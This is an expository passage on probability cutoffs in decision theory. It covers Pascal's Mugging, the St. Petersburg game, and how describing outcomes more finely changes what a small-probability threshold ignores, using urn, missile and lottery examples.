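# Probability cutoffs and the description of outcomes: naive, state, stochastic and tail discounting

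## What does a probability cutoff do, and what is it applied to?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Some decision theorists add a probability cutoff, a small number below which they treat any probability as zero when deciding. Philosophers call such views probability discounting. Although "discounting" usually suggests a partial reduction, here it means reducing the probability to zero. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), an Oxford doctoral thesis in philosophy, examines these views in detail, sorting them into several rival rules and looking for the most plausible one.

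### One small gamble

Someone draws a ball at random from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. Ball 1 pays $300, ball 2 pays $200, each of balls 3 to 50 pays $10, and the other 50 pay nothing.

A prospect is an option whose result is uncertain. We can describe it by listing its possible outcomes, meaning what the agent might end up with, and their probabilities. For example, a random draw from an urn of 100 balls might pay $300 with probability 0.01, $200 with probability 0.01, $10 with probability 0.48, and nothing with probability 0.50. A state is a way the world might be that determines what every available option would yield, such as ball 37 being drawn. Many states can lead to the same outcome. In this example, 48 different balls lead to $10.

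A partition divides the possibilities into non-overlapping cells that together cover everything. "Ball 1; ball 2; balls 3 to 50; balls 51 to 100" is a partition with four cells. A refinement splits cells further. Separating balls 3 to 26 from balls 27 to 50 gives five cells, and separating every ball gives a hundred. Those hundred cells could be split again by whether the person drawing uses the left hand or the right.

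The standard way to value a prospect is by its expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the calculation in three steps: list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. In symbols, for a prospect X,

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

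where the sum runs over the outcomes o, p(o) is the probability of o and u(o) is its utility. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, the urn is worth 3 + 2 + 4.80 + 0 = 9.80. Expected utility theory tells the agent to take whichever option has the highest total, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to pursue one's ends.

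### Why anyone wanted a cutoff

In a sum of this kind, a large enough utility can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Two cases have persuaded some philosophers that this is a fault.

Pascal's Mugging gets its name from a 2007 piece by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. In the version that Kosonen uses, the stranger makes a promise instead. He claims to be an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and asks Pascal for ten livres, promising to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal is almost certain that this is a lie. Suppose he puts the chance of its being true at one in ten quadrillion, and his ten livres are worth one happy day to him. The offer is then worth 100 happy days in expectation, so an expected utility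 maximizer pays. Being more sceptical doesn't obviously help, because if Pascal's utilities have no upper limit, the stranger can raise the promise enough to outweigh any probability above zero. The philosopher Peter Baumann objects that the probability ought to fall faster than the promised utility rises. That would stop the stranger, but only if the probability falls fast enough for every promise he might make.

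The other case is the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. The chance that the game ends on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length of game adds one dollar to the expected winnings. There are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected winnings are infinite, and an agent who maximizes expected money would pay any finite price to play. Yet a player who pays $20 loses money in 15 games out of 16, and the game's expected value exceeds every prize it can pay. Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less the more money a person has, which makes the expected utility finite. But the same problem arises if the prizes are something that doesn't lose value in this way, such as, perhaps, days of life.

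A familiar defence of expected utility does little to support it in such cases. The defence is that over many repetitions the average gain is very likely to come close to the expected value, so maximizing expected utility is very likely to be the best policy. Kosonen replies with a series of 20 million offers, each ruinous if it fails, with a combined chance of success of one in a googolplex. Taking them all can be better in expectation, but refusing them all is overwhelmingly likely to be the better policy, so the defence's own reasoning favours refusal.

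Instead of using a cutoff, one could put an upper limit on utility or simply pay the mugger. But the cutoff is almost as old as the St. Petersburg game itself. Daniel's cousin Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the first version, with a die rather than a coin, to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in 1713. Their letters are translated into English in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In February 1714 Nicolaus concluded that the usual rule for valuing a gamble must sometimes fail, because very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even when they add a great deal to the expectation. He also thought that a single ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes is worth less than the total money divided by the number of tickets, but Montmort was not willing to give up the usual rule.

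The proposal has modern defenders. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that agents ought to discount very small probabilities to zero, whatever the utilities of the outcomes, because expected utility maximizers can needlessly end up, with high probability, poor and close to death. Nicholas J. J. Smith had argued in a 2014 article in *Mind* for the weaker claim that rationality permits but does not require such discounting. Beckstead and Thomas, who criticize the view, call it "Nicolausian discounting".

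### Dropping and rescaling

The agent chooses a threshold, t, and drops whatever has a probability below t. *An epistemic defense of rounding down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes the general procedure as rounding very low probabilities down to 0 and then maximizing expected value over what remains. Kosonen, following Smith, adds a step before the maximizing. The surviving probabilities no longer sum to one, so the agent conditionalizes. She supposes that nothing she has dropped will happen, and divides each surviving probability by the total that survives.

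Suppose we apply a cutoff of t = 0.015 to the amounts of money in the urn example. This cutoff is implausibly high, but it keeps the arithmetic short. We drop the $300 and $200 prizes, because each has probability 0.01. That leaves $10 with probability 0.48 and nothing with probability 0.50. We divide these by their total, 0.98, to get probabilities of about 0.49 and 0.51. The urn is now worth about $4.90, half of what it was worth before.

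Without the division, verdicts depend on where the utility scale starts. Bernoulli left it out in 1728, when he multiplied the neglected prizes by 0 and added up the rest. Calculated his way, the urn is worth $4.80, which beats a sure $3. Adding $100 to every possible result of both options raises the sure thing to $103 but the urn only to $102.80, because the extra $100 counts in just 98 cases out of 100. The preference flips, even though both options have improved by the same amount whatever happens. With the division, the urn rises by the full $100 and still wins.

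An agent usually conditionalizes when she learns a new fact. Here she has learned nothing, and her beliefs stay the same. If Pascal discounts, he still gives the stranger's story a one in ten quadrillion chance of being true, but he ignores that chance when he decides whether to pay.

### A small probability of what?

A rule to drop whatever falls below t must also specify what the probabilities are probabilities of. Bernoulli ran into this difficulty in a 1728 letter to the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who had replaced the die with a coin and set the prizes at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 coins and so on. Bernoulli imagined a man of good sense who refuses to pay 20 coins for the game because he regards winning that much as impossible. If the man neglects the combined chance of winning any prize above 20 coins, which is 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/32, he treats every probability up to and including 1/32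 as null. The 16-coin prize has a probability of exactly 1/32, so it is dropped too, and the game is worth 2 coins. If he instead neglects each of the large prizes separately, the likeliest of them has probability 1/64, so a probability of 1/32 still counts. The 16-coin prize then stays in, and the game is worth 2½ coins, although the man's attitude to risk is the same. (Bernoulli's letter to Cramer gives 2 in both cases; the figure of 2½ appears in a 1732 letter to Daniel.)

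Modern versions of the view also differ in what they apply the threshold to. The simplest applies it to the probability that the agent gets a particular outcome exactly, as in the urn calculation above.

A second possibility is to apply it to states. States have to settle what every option would yield, so it matters what else is on offer. Suppose the agent could take a side bet instead of the urn's ordinary prizes, and that the side bet pays $150 if ball 3 comes out and nothing otherwise. Dividing the draw by what the two options pay gives five states:

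| State | Probability | Urn pays | Side bet pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball 1 | 0.01 | $300 | $0 |
| Ball 2 | 0.01 | $200 | $0 |
| Ball 3 | 0.01 | $10 | $150 |
| Balls 4–50 | 0.47 | $10 | $0 |
| Balls 51–100 | 0.50 | $0 | $0 |

With t still at 0.015, ball 3 is now ignored along with balls 1 and 2. That leaves 97 balls, of which 47 pay $10, so the urn is worth about 4.85 instead of 4.90. The difference is small, but Kosonen makes the general point that an improbable state can lead to an outcome that is not improbable, so a rule that ignores states may remove some of the probability of an outcome that the other rule would leave alone. Applying the cutoff to states also has some appeal. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives the example of someone working to prevent a global catastrophe. The catastrophe may be fairly likely, but the state in which this person's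 effort decides whether it happens is very unlikely. Anyone who thinks that such a remote chance of making a difference should count for nothing has a reason to ignore that state.

The threshold can also apply to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The chance of getting exactly $200 from the urn is 0.01, so a test on single outcomes would ignore that prize. But the chance of getting $200 or more is 0.02, which is above the threshold, so only the step from $200 to $300 is too improbable to count. For losses, the threshold applies to the chance of doing at least as badly. This approach resembles Bernoulli's thought about the chance of winning any prize above 20 coins.

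### Description invariance

Whichever of these one picks, somebody has to divide up the possibilities before anyone can compare a probability with t. The urn has a natural-looking list of four amounts, but one could just as truthfully list a hundred balls, or two hundred combinations of ball and hand. A rule is description invariant if it gives the same verdict however one divides or labels the same possibilities. A rule that lacks this property is partition dependent. (Psychologists use "partition dependence" for a different matter, a bias in which people's judgments of probability vary with how they divide up the possibilities, as in the experiments of Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004).)

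Expected utility is description invariant. Splitting a cell into pieces with the same utility never changes the total, because (p + q)u = pu + qu. For example, splitting the $10 cell into balls 3 to 26 and balls 27 to 50 leaves its contribution at 4.80, since 0.48 × 10 = 0.24 × 10 + 0.24 × 10.

Some changes that look like redescriptions alter the agent's evidence or utilities, so it is not a problem if the verdict changes too. If she hears that the ball has an even number, she has new evidence and her probabilities should change. If the $10 turns out to be a voucher for a shop she dislikes, the utilities are different.

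Pure redescription, by contrast, changes nothing that the agent cares about. The urn holds the same balls, they pay the same sums, and each has the same chance of being drawn. If dividing the list of prizes more finely turns a good gamble into a bad one, the verdict depends partly on how the list was drawn up. Someone could then talk an agent who followed such a rule into or out of a gamble without offering new information or a different prize.

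## Why does a finer description change what the cutoff ignores?

When someone splits a cell of a partition, each part is at most as probable as the whole was. A part can therefore fall below the threshold even though the whole was far above it. The urn has enough balls to show how much this matters. With the threshold at 0.015, an agent can list the possible draws in at least four ways, all of them accurate:

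| How she lists the draw | What survives the cutoff | Value of the urn |
|---|---|---|
| By amount of money | $10 (0.48) and nothing (0.50) | about $4.90 |
| Each winning ball singly, blanks together | nothing (0.50) | $0 |
| Winning balls by amount, each blank singly | $10 (0.48) | $10 |
| Every ball singly | no cell at all | none |

Expected utility theory values the urn at $9.80 in every row. An agent who uses the cutoff to choose between the urn and a sure $5 takes the $5 in the first two rows and the urn in the third. In the fourth, the cutoff gives her no answer because it excludes every possible outcome, and rescaling the probabilities would mean dividing by zero.

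Kosonen calls this the Outcome Individuation Problem. Individuating outcomes means deciding when two results count as the same outcome. With enough detail (which ball, which hand, what time of day), every outcome becomes so specific that its probability is negligible. Kosonen asks whether some privileged way of individuating outcomes avoids this. The second and third rows are in one way worse than the fourth, because the agent gets a definite number and doesn't know, as she does in the fourth, that something has gone wrong.

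### Gambles in which every result is unlikely

Some gambles have no likely result even when outcomes are described only by the money they pay, so the trouble doesn't come only from pointless detail, such as which hand draws the ball. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a lottery that picks a whole number K at random, from −1 up to some large N, and pays K dollars. Each of the N + 2 possible numbers has probability 1/(N + 2), which is below any given threshold above zero if N is large enough.

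Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and N is 999. Each of the 1,001 numbers has a probability of just under 0.001. The player has one chance in 1,001 of losing a dollar and the same chance of breaking even. Otherwise she wins something, and on average she gains $499. The game is plainly worth playing, but if she ignores every result with a probability below 0.01, she ignores all of them, because each one falls below the threshold.

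Pruss considers a more charitable reading, on which the agent drops improbable results only until their total probability reaches the threshold. In this example she could drop ten numbers, since 10/1,001 is just under 0.01, but Pruss points out that the instruction to ignore small probabilities doesn't settle where to start. If she drops the lowest ten, the game is worth $504, and if she drops the highest ten, it is worth $494. This small gap grows if the number 999 pays ten million dollars instead of $999. If she starts from the top, she drops that prize and still values the game at $494, but if she starts from the bottom, she keeps it and values the game at more than $10,000.

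Lowering the threshold could make the numbers in this lottery count again, but it doesn't help when the possible results form a continuum. Beckstead and Thomas consider a prospect of x years of happy life, with x a real number chosen at random between 0 and 1. Each exact value of x has probability zero, so every outcome falls below every positive threshold. Kosonen gives the example of an ideally shaped dart thrown at a board on which each point yields a different utility. The dart is certain to hit some point, but the probability of hitting any particular point may be zero.

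Expected utility theory copes with such cases by replacing the sum with an integral. The random fraction of a year is worth half a year, because

∫₀¹ x dx = ½.

The calculation uses the probabilities of ranges, so it doesn't need any exact value of x to have a positive probability. A discounter could also use ranges, but then her result would depend on how wide she makes them. With a threshold of 0.003, if she divides the line from 0 to 1 into 333 equal intervals, they all count because each has a probability slightly above the threshold, but if she divides it into 334, none of them count.

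Kosonen notes a possible reply, that cases in which every outcome has probability zero are too rare in practice to worry about. This reply has some force against the dart example but none against Pruss's lottery, which is finite and which anyone could run with 1,001 numbered tickets.

It also doesn't help with a more ordinary offer that Beckstead and Thomas describe, in which the devil offers a ½ chance of ten years of happy life and otherwise nothing. Someone who counts "ten years of happy life" as one payoff will accept. But those ten years could go in a great many slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who lists them separately ignores them all but still counts getting nothing as a single outcome with probability ½. She is then indifferent to the offer, which Beckstead and Thomas consider patently incorrect. She makes the same mistake as the agent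 in the second row of the urn table, who split the good results and left the bad one whole.

### Two commanders and two missiles

Splitting the bad results instead makes a dangerous act look safe. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a new missile. Both believe they have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore any state with a probability below 0.003. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. If Doris's malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, which hold 99 and 101 people.

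| | Missile works | Missile malfunctions | Verdict with t = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris | 0.996 | 0.004: 100 people die | Do not fire |
| Doris | 0.996 | 0.002: 99 people die; 0.002: 101 people die | Fire |

Boris can't ignore a probability of 0.004, so he must not test. Doris ignores both of her bad states, treats success as certain, and fires. Yet the two missiles are equally likely to malfunction, and each test causes 0.4 deaths in expectation.

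Barrington notes in a footnote that Boris and Doris are in different situations, each using the description that suits their own, rather than in one situation described in two ways. He thinks this makes the case harder to escape. When two descriptions of one situation lead to different verdicts, a defender of the cutoff can say that one of the descriptions is the right one. Here each commander already has the right description, so the defender can't correct either of them.

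Barrington's example has a gap. To represent an absolute duty, he gives the killing of civilians a value of minus infinity, whether 99, 100 or 101 people die. Doris's two bad states therefore have the same value, and a defender who lumps together results of equal value could merge them into one cell with probability 0.004. But the example also works with finite values. Suppose that a successful test is worth 10 and each death is worth −1,000. Without a cutoff, firing is worth 9.96 − 400 = −390.04 to both commanders. With the cutoff, it is still worth −390.04 to Boris, but it is worth +10 to Doris. The three death tolls now differ in value, so merging Doris's two states would ignore a difference that she cares about.

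In a slightly different version of the story, only the description changes. Boris knows that a faulty missile is equally likely to veer east or west, and that either way it will hit the same building and kill the same 100 people. If he lists "veers east" and "veers west" separately, each has a probability of 0.002, so the cutoff ignores both and he too may fire.

Barrington observes that any number of states can share the probability of a violation, so a discounter may end up ignoring arbitrarily large risks. Suppose a missile has a 90% chance of malfunctioning and, if it does, is equally likely to hit any of 301 buildings. The probability of hitting any particular building is 0.9/301, or about 0.00299. A commander with a threshold of 0.003 ignores each of these possibilities and fires, although the missile is very likely to kill people.

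### Why no positive threshold agrees with itself

These cases are instances of a general result. Consider a rule that evaluates each cell of a partition separately, dropping those with a probability below t and keeping the rest. Assume that we can split any event into finitely many cells, each with a probability below t. Assume also that refining the partition by splitting a cell never changes which possibilities the rule drops.

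1. Take any event E, however probable.
2. By the assumption, we can split E into cells that each have a probability below t.
3. The rule drops each of those cells, so after the split it has dropped the whole of E.
4. Since splitting must make no difference, the rule must also drop E before the split.
5. E could be any event, so the rule must drop everything, including what is certain to happen.

But the rule keeps any cell with a probability of t or more, and a certainty has a probability of 1, so no threshold above 0 and up to 1 can meet the requirement. A threshold of t = 0 meets it, because no probability is below 0, but then the rule never drops anything and is the same as expected utility theory without a cutoff.

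In the urn table, the finer description changed the verdicts as well as what the rule dropped, so the rule fails description invariance even if that demands only the same verdicts. The same method works on any prospect with a good and a bad result that each have a probability of at least t. If we split the good result finely and leave the bad one whole, the prospect looks as poor as its bad result. If we split the bad one instead, it looks as attractive as its good result.

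The assumption about splitting is easy to satisfy by tossing a fair coin that has nothing to do with the decision and recording the sequence of heads and tails. Each toss halves every cell, so k tosses split an event into 2ᵏ cells of equal probability. Nine tosses are enough to split even a certain event into cells with probabilities below 0.003, because 1/512 is about 0.002.

Getting below a much lower threshold only takes more tosses. Kosonen reports three thresholds that defenders of discounting have proposed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. His contemporary, the mathematician Condorcet, chose 1 in 144,768, also based on mortality figures. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion. It takes 14 tosses to get below Buffon's threshold, 18 for Condorcet's and 51 for Monton's.

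Beckstead and Thomas assume a non-atomic probability space, which means that we can always split an event of positive probability into less probable parts that still have positive probability. The simplest example is a point chosen at random on a line.

The argument can fail if there are atoms, which are possibilities that no one can split. Suppose there are only three atoms, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and each leads to a different prize. If t is 0.003, the agent drops the third however she describes the situation, so a positive threshold gives a stable answer. If every atom has a probability of at least t, she never drops anything and maximizes expected utility. But the instability returns if two atoms of 0.002 lead to the same prize, since she keeps them if she lists them together as 0.004 and drops them if she lists them separately. The three-atom example also doesn't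 apply to an agent who can consider even one irrelevant coin, tossed often enough, because she can split each possibility by the results of the tosses.

### Why expected utility escapes

Expected utility theory avoids the problem because, as the urn showed earlier, splitting a cell leaves the total unchanged. We can ask whether any other way of weighting cells would do the same. Write w(p) for the weight that a decision rule gives to a cell of probability p. For splitting to make no difference, the weights of the parts must add up to the weight of the whole:

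w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q).

Expected utility theory uses w(p) = p, which meets this condition. The cutoff uses w(p) = p when p is at least t and 0 otherwise. With t = 0.003, it gives full weight to an outcome with probability 0.004, but no weight if that outcome is split into two with probability 0.002 each. Rescaling the remaining weights afterwards doesn't restore the weight of the ignored outcomes.

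Softening the cutoff doesn't help either. Suppose an agent weights each cell by the square of its probability, so that weights fade gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold. Two cells of 0.002 then have half the combined weight of one cell of 0.004. If weights can't be negative, the only functions that keep the total weight the same when a cell is split are fixed multiples of p, which give ordinary expected utility after rescaling. A vague threshold has the same problem, because enough splitting can turn a cell clearly above the vague region into cells clearly below it.

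This limitation applies only to rules that assess each cell by its own probability. A rule could instead apply the cutoff to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, or allow only certain partitions, such as the one that separates two outcomes exactly when the agent prefers one to the other.

### Do existing versions of the view avoid the problem?

As Kosonen reports it, Smith's version applies the threshold to outcomes, but Smith holds that the threshold might not apply to prospects with only finitely many possible outcomes, and that it may differ from one situation to another. If finite prospects are exempt, Doris must count both of her bad states, and Pruss's lottery is worth playing. But then a simple version of Pascal's Mugging is exempt too, because the stranger either keeps his promise or doesn't. The exemption also depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes.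 A sure $10 is one outcome, but it becomes infinitely many if we also record on which toss a coin first lands heads.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton states the rule in terms of "possibilities" with very small probabilities. Winning more than 20 coins and winning exactly 32 are both possibilities, so the word alone doesn't determine how to partition the outcomes.

Barrington cites Monton and a 2014 article by the philosopher Alan Hájek for supplementing the view with a principle that agents always prefer a dominating act. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. Under this principle, an agent would accept the devil's offer when it has no drawback, because a chance of ten happy years dominates getting nothing. But Beckstead and Thomas reply that the principle gives no plausible answer when one option almost dominates another.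 If accepting also brings a moment's headache, it no longer dominates refusing, and an agent who has split the ten years into tiny cells will refuse. The principle doesn't stop Doris from firing either, because firing is better if the missile works, so not firing doesn't dominate it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, raise a parallel problem about dividing up people. In risk management, a de minimis risk is so small that a decision-maker may ignore it. They argue that whether a risk is small enough to ignore must depend on the context, including how many people bear it. Suppose a chemical gives each of ten million people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. If 10,000 towns of 1,000 people each decide separately and ignore risks below 0.003, every town ignores the chemical, because the chance that one of its residents will die is only about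 0.001. Across the country, though, about ten deaths are expected, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000.

As in the Outcome Individuation Problem, the decision-maker here ignores a large probability by dividing it into small ones. The two cases differ because the Outcome Individuation Problem divides outcomes into mutually exclusive cells, whereas people can die in several towns at once. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the decision should cover the whole population over time. They add that no real regulator could do this, because it would require predicting the long-run effects of this chemical together with those of future chemicals.

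### Believing what is probable enough

The same difficulty arises in the theory of belief as the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg posed in the early 1960s. Suppose that a person believes any claim whose probability is above 0.997, and that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so she believes of each one that it will lose. If she combines these beliefs, she must believe that no ticket will win, although she is certain that one will.

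One response is that someone can believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without having to believe that they all will. A discounter can't easily say the same about the cells she drops, because when she rescales the remaining probabilities, she supposes that none of the dropped cells will come true.

Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief keeps a person's beliefs consistent in a different way, and it makes those beliefs depend on how she partitions the possibilities. Roughly, she should believe something only if it would stay more probable than not after she learned anything compatible with it. Suppose her partition lists all 1,000 tickets. She might then learn that the winner is either ticket 7 or ticket 8, which would lower the probability that ticket 7 loses to one half, so she shouldn't believe that ticket 7 will lose. If her partition contains only "ticket 7 wins" and "ticket 7 loses",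 she can't learn that, and she may believe that ticket 7 will lose.

This dependence on description may be tolerable for belief. Someone who wonders only whether ticket 7 will win is asking a different question from someone who wonders which ticket will win, so perhaps their beliefs can differ. The dependence is harder to accept for decisions. Boris has one missile and one button, and whether he should press the button can't plausibly depend on whether he thought to distinguish east from west.

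## Is there one correct way to divide up the outcomes?

Boris could reply that he should never have separated "veers east" from "veers west", because the same 100 people die either way. If every decision has one correct list of outcomes, applying the cutoff to that list always gives the same verdict, and the other descriptions don't matter.

Testing this reply requires an exact statement of the rule. Kosonen calls the simplest version of the cutoff naive discounting. It ranks a prospect X at least as high as a prospect Y exactly when EU_pd(X) ≥ EU_pd(Y), where "pd" stands for "probability-discounted" and

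EU_pd(X) = [Σ p(o) × u(o)] / [Σ p(o)].

Both sums include only outcomes o whose probability p(o) is at least t, and the division is the rescaling step. The agent applies the test to each prospect separately, so she may ignore one set of possibilities when valuing X and a different set when valuing Y.

The formula takes the list of outcomes as given, so it needs a principle for deciding when two results count as the same outcome.

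### Counting outcomes by preference

Kosonen considers a principle she calls Individuation by Preference, on which two outcomes are different if and only if the agent has a preference between them. Each level of utility is then one outcome, however many ways it can be reached. The 48 balls that pay $10 count as a single outcome with probability 0.48, and Boris can't separate east from west. The principle also groups things that have little in common. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple, and has a 0.008 chance of each. With a threshold of 0.01, she would ignore both if she listed them separately, but under this principle they are one outcome with probability 0.016, so she takes it into account.

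With this principle, naive discounting is description invariant. The agent adds up the probabilities of all cells with the same utility and then compares the total with t, so splitting a cell doesn't change the total. The earlier proof that no positive threshold gives stable answers doesn't apply, because it concerned rules that compare each cell with t separately. The agent can still refuse Pascal's mugger, since any outcome as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days remains very improbable.

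In a footnote, Kosonen contrasts this with a principle that the philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991, on which two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome had a different problem in mind. In one of his examples, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, but the circle disappears if staying home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying home after turning down the mountains. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that decision theorists often use such redescriptions to protect the requirements of rationality from counterexamples, and that Broome saw that the requirements become vacuous if anyone may draw any distinction. His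 principle therefore allows a distinction between two outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

The two principles can disagree about what a discounter should ignore. Suppose a superstitious agent always slightly prefers a higher-numbered ball to a lower one that pays the same. If her preferences determine what counts as a separate outcome, every ball in the urn is one, and at t = 0.015 she ignores them all. But if her superstition gives her no rational ground for a preference, balls that pay the same are a single outcome under Broome's principle, and the urn is again worth $4.90.

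But Broome's principle does worse in Doris's case. If she regards any killing of civilians as infinitely bad, the two accidents count as one outcome by her own preferences, and she must not fire. If it would be rational to prefer fewer deaths, they count as two outcomes under Broome's principle, and she ignores both.

### When every level of utility is improbable

Neither principle helps with Pruss's lottery, where the 1,001 numbers pay 1,001 different sums and a player has good reason to prefer more money to less. Kosonen suggests that in such cases the agent might lower her threshold until she no longer ignores every outcome. Since all the numbers are equally likely, a threshold low enough to include one includes them all, and the game is worth its full $499.

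The suggestion works less well when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose the player loses a dollar with probability 0.002, and each of the thousand numbers from 0 to 999 has a probability of 0.000998. An agent who starts with a threshold of 0.01 and lowers it until at least one outcome meets it will stop at 0.002, where only the loss counts. She values the game at minus one dollar, although she would win money more than 99 times in 100 and gain about $498 on average.

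Lowering the threshold can also bring back the long shots that the cutoff was meant to exclude. In a lottery with a billion equally likely tickets and a billion different prizes, an agent who counts any ticket has to count them all, including one that pays an astronomical sum. A lower threshold also doesn't solve the problem of the ideal dart, because each point the dart could hit has probability zero.

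Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that this difficulty is general. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, but intuitively the agent should not ignore any of them. She therefore needs a procedure for distinguishing these outcomes from the ones she may ignore. According to Cibinel, any such procedure either has the same problem as expected utility theory, which lets tiny chances of enormous value determine her choices, or gives her circular preferences like Maurice's.

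### The extra dollar

The cutoff rarely excludes every outcome, and a defender might accept some awkward results when it does. But Individuation by Preference also fails in a case where one outcome is very likely and only two others are improbable.

Let the cutoff t be 0.01 and let each dollar be worth one unit of utility. A gamble offers a 0.015 chance of $1,000,000 and otherwise nothing. Both outcomes pass the cutoff, so the gamble is worth $15,000, as in expected utility theory. Now suppose someone improves the gamble by paying one dollar more in half of the winning cases.

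| What the winning cases pay | Outcomes that count | Value with the cutoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 in all of them | $1,000,000 (0.015); nothing (0.985) | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| $1,000,000 in half, $1,000,001 in half | nothing (0.985) | $0 | $15,000.0075 |
| $1,000,001 in all of them | $1,000,001 (0.015); nothing (0.985) | $15,000.015 | $15,000.015 |

In the second row each prize has a probability of 0.0075, so the agent ignores both. The extra dollar adds less than a cent to the expected value, but it makes the gamble worthless to her. She would pay $100 to have the dollar removed, since the original gamble is still worth $14,900 after the payment. She would be equally glad to receive a second unlikely dollar, in the other half of the winning cases.

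For losses, the same effect makes an agent ignore a risk. An agent who faces a 0.015 chance of losing $1,000,000 values her position at −$15,000. If half of the losing cases cost her a dollar more, she values it at zero, even though her position is now worse.

Individuation by Preference counts the two prizes as different outcomes because she prefers the extra dollar, and Broome's principle does too because that preference is rational. Lowering the threshold until at least one outcome is above it doesn't help, because the outcome of winning nothing already is. Beckstead and Thomas object that the usual form of discounting gives great importance to arbitrarily small differences between outcomes, and the difference here could be a cent instead of a dollar.

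Strictly speaking, the verdict no longer depends on how the outcomes are described, because the second gamble does pay a dollar more in some cases. But an agent who was troubled that her choice could depend on whether she had distinguished east from west has little reason to be content if it depends on a difference of one dollar in a million.

### A threshold that moves with the partition

One possible fix is to lower the threshold whenever the partition is finer. If a win can come in two forms instead of one, the agent might halve her threshold to 0.005. Both prizes then count, and the gamble is worth slightly more than $15,000. Doris could likewise halve her threshold to 0.0015, which would stop her from firing.

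Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile is a little safer than Boris's. The chance that it malfunctions and kills 100 people is just under the threshold of 0.003, say 0.0029. Morris may ignore that risk, so he may fire.

Now someone offers Morris one of n prizes if the missile works. The prizes differ in value and are equally likely. With 400 prizes, the 0.9971 chance of success splits into 400 outcomes with a probability of about 0.0025 each. These outcomes and the malfunction all fall below 0.003, so none of them passes the cutoff. Because the partition is now much finer, Morris lowers his threshold until the prizes count. But the malfunction is more probable than any single prize, so every threshold that includes the prizes also includes the malfunction. Morris must now count the 100 deaths, so the offer of a prize has made a permissible test impermissible.

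The reversal doesn't depend on Barrington's assumption that the deaths are infinitely bad. If a successful test is worth 10 and each death −1,000, as before, firing without the bonus is worth 10 to Morris, because he ignores the malfunction. If the prizes are worth 5 on average, firing with the bonus is worth 0.9971 × 15 − 0.0029 × 100,000, or about −275. He would fire with the bonus only if the average prize were worth more than 280. Barrington applies the cutoff to states, but applying it to outcomes leads to the same reversal, because firing has a different result in each state here.

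A threshold can also change automatically with the partition. The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach has proposed comparing each state's probability with that of its most probable alternative instead of with a fixed number. Barrington supposes that the relative threshold is 0.003, and that a test is safe with probability 0.998 and violates a duty with probability 0.002. The violation is too improbable to count. If the agent then splits the safe state into two equally probable states, the most probable alternative is half as probable as before, so the effective cutoff falls from about 0.003 to 0.0015. The violation now counts, and the agent must not proceed. Splitting the safe state further could rule out acts with an arbitrarily small chance of violating a duty.

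The discounter might instead set a new threshold for each decision. Barrington tests this with a clinician who regards killing a patient as infinitely bad. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1 in 100 million chance of being defective and lethal. She has idly mixed another dose with a chemical that turned it pink, and that dose has a 1 in a million chance. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, she ignores both risks and doesn't mind which dose she injects. To avoid that result, the discounter lowers the threshold to 1 in 50 million. The clinician now prefers the ordinary dose to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the pink dose.

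Then a new batch arrives with a defect rate of 1 in a billion. To rank the new dose above the ordinary one, the discounter has to move the threshold again, to between the two risks. But then the ordinary dose's risk counts, and the clinician prefers no vaccine to the ordinary dose. Adding the new batch has reversed her preference between those two options, though neither has changed.

### Merging neighbouring payoffs

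The extra dollar caused the problem by splitting one prize into two that were almost the same. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, proposes that the agent recombine such prizes before applying the cutoff. She would group neighbouring payoffs into bins until each bin is probable enough to count, replace the payoffs in each bin with their average, and then calculate expected value as usual. This would also let her handle a continuum of payoffs.

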